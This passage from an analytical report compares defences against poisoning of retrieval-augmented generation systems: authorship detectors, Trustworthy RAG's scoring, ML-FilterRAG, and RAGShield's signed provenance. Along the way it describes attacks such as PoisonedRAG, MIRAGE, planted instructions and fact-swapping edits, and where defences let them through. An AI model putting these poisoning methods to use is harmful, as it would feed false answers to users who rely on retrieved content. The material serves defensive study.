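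Suppose the warning sign is that a site is new and obscure, and that this is true of every poisoned passage and 2% of legitimate ones, which gives the ratio of 50. If models wrote 60% of the legitimate passages on such sites, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 57% of them. The flag's ratio would then be 95/57, or about 1.7, instead of 4, and the final probability would be 0.8% instead of 2%. If models wrote all the legitimate text on such sites, the flag would add nothing. An operator should measure how often legitimate passages show both signs, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

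*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines five signals of poisoning, none of which is authorship: suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and documents whose vectors lie far from the others. The paper calls the signals independent but also reports that a planted instruction triggers both the phrase rules and the check for contradictions within a document. A legitimate tutorial that quotes such an instruction might also trigger both, in which case the second alarm would add little evidence of poisoning.

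Giri and colleagues' system adds weighted scores instead of multiplying ratios. It calculates a trust score as 0.4 × factuality + 0.35 × consistency + 0.25 × (1 − probability of poison). Even if a document is certain to be poisoned, the last term lowers its score by only 0.25, so the system applies a further penalty when the probability of poison exceeds 0.7. In a test with about 15 poisoned samples out of 100, the system caught 40% of them with no false alarms. In separate tests of each attack, it caught every planted instruction but no case in which the attacker had swapped one name or number for another. Adding an authorship detector would hardly help with those swaps, since they leave nearly all of the original wording unchanged.

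### No poison classifier with an authorship score

A search found no study that uses an authorship score as a feature in a poison classifier. The closest method is ML-FilterRAG, from *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved passage. It then measures how densely the passage repeats words from the question and that answer, and gives this measure to a simple classifier along with perplexity and two other features.

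On Natural Questions with GPT-4, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 87% to 3%. The system answered 81.0% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% with an unpoisoned corpus. However, the experimenters poisoned half of the retrieved passages, and they did not report results without the perplexity feature, so its contribution is unknown. The feature may not describe the passage at all, because its plotted values, between 1.0 and 1.6, are so low that they probably measure how confidently the small model gave its short answer.

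*MIRAGE* (2025), which presents a poisoning attack, uses a cruder authorship cue. To measure how well the planted documents blend in, it has a language model rank documents by how suspicious they look. The instructions list "overly formal, robotic, or artificially constructed sentences" as one of six signs of poisoning. An accurate museum page written in a chatbot's style could also match that description.

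To find out whether an authorship score helps a classifier detect poisoned documents, researchers would need to train the same classifier with and without the score, on a corpus that contains legitimate machine-written passages.

### Exclude machine text, judge its quality or verify its source

Huang and colleagues argue for filtering out machine-written text in general. They worry less about attackers than about errors building up as models write from other models' output, and about human writing disappearing from search results. For an operator who shares these concerns, correctly flagging a machine-written page is a success even if the page is harmless. But the case for filtering then has to rest on those concerns, because filtering can lower the share of right answers, as it did with the released version of HC3.

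Google Search judges pages by quality, and Google (2023) told site owners that it wanted original, high-quality content however it was produced. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", meaning the production of many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether by people, software or both. The rule is still part of Google's spam policies. Google's current guidance allows generative AI, asks for accuracy, quality and relevance, and warns that using it to make many pages without adding value may break the rule. Google also tells the people who rate its results that use of these tools does not by itself determine a page's rating, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*.

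Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search. This rule fits poisoning better than a rule about authorship, because it would cover a hoax written by a person but not an honest machine-written page. Enforcing it still depends on recognising the manipulation, which Google failed to do when it repeated Thomas Germain's hoax hot dog ranking.

In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) proposes verifying where documents come from instead of analysing their wording. Each document must carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The system rejects unsigned and forged documents, then multiplies each remaining document's similarity score by a trust value, from 1.0 for sources such as the US Federal Register down to 0.1 for unknown ones. Depending on the checks, it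 answers normally, answers with a warning about the source, or refuses to answer. An operator can infer more about intent from a signature than from a watermark, because a signature identifies who published the text rather than what generated it.

Patil tested the design on 500 passages from Natural Questions with 63 attack documents. Signatures alone stopped outsiders but not insiders with valid keys, whose attacks succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, the same as with no defence. Adding checks against existing trusted documents reduced their success rate to zero in 200 queries. Insiders who edited existing documents still succeeded 17.5% of the time. The attacks were weak, succeeding at most 13% of the time without any defence. The program also only simulated the signatures.

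The paper also claims that if a share *s* of the documents have valid signatures, outsiders' success rate falls to at most (1 − *s*) times its usual level. This doesn't follow if the system still accepts some unsigned documents. PoisonedRAG needed only five passages among millions, so an attacker who can add five unsigned ones may succeed as often as before, unless the system ranks unsigned documents lower.

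Signed provenance suits a government agency that indexes its own publications. Most of the open web is unsigned, so a system that required signatures would exclude the rabbit breeder and the dog walker as well as the attacker. A signature also doesn't make a claim true, since Germain could have signed his page. In a signed collection, an authorship detector could still help spot a stolen key if the thief published enough machine-written text to change how often the detector flags that source.
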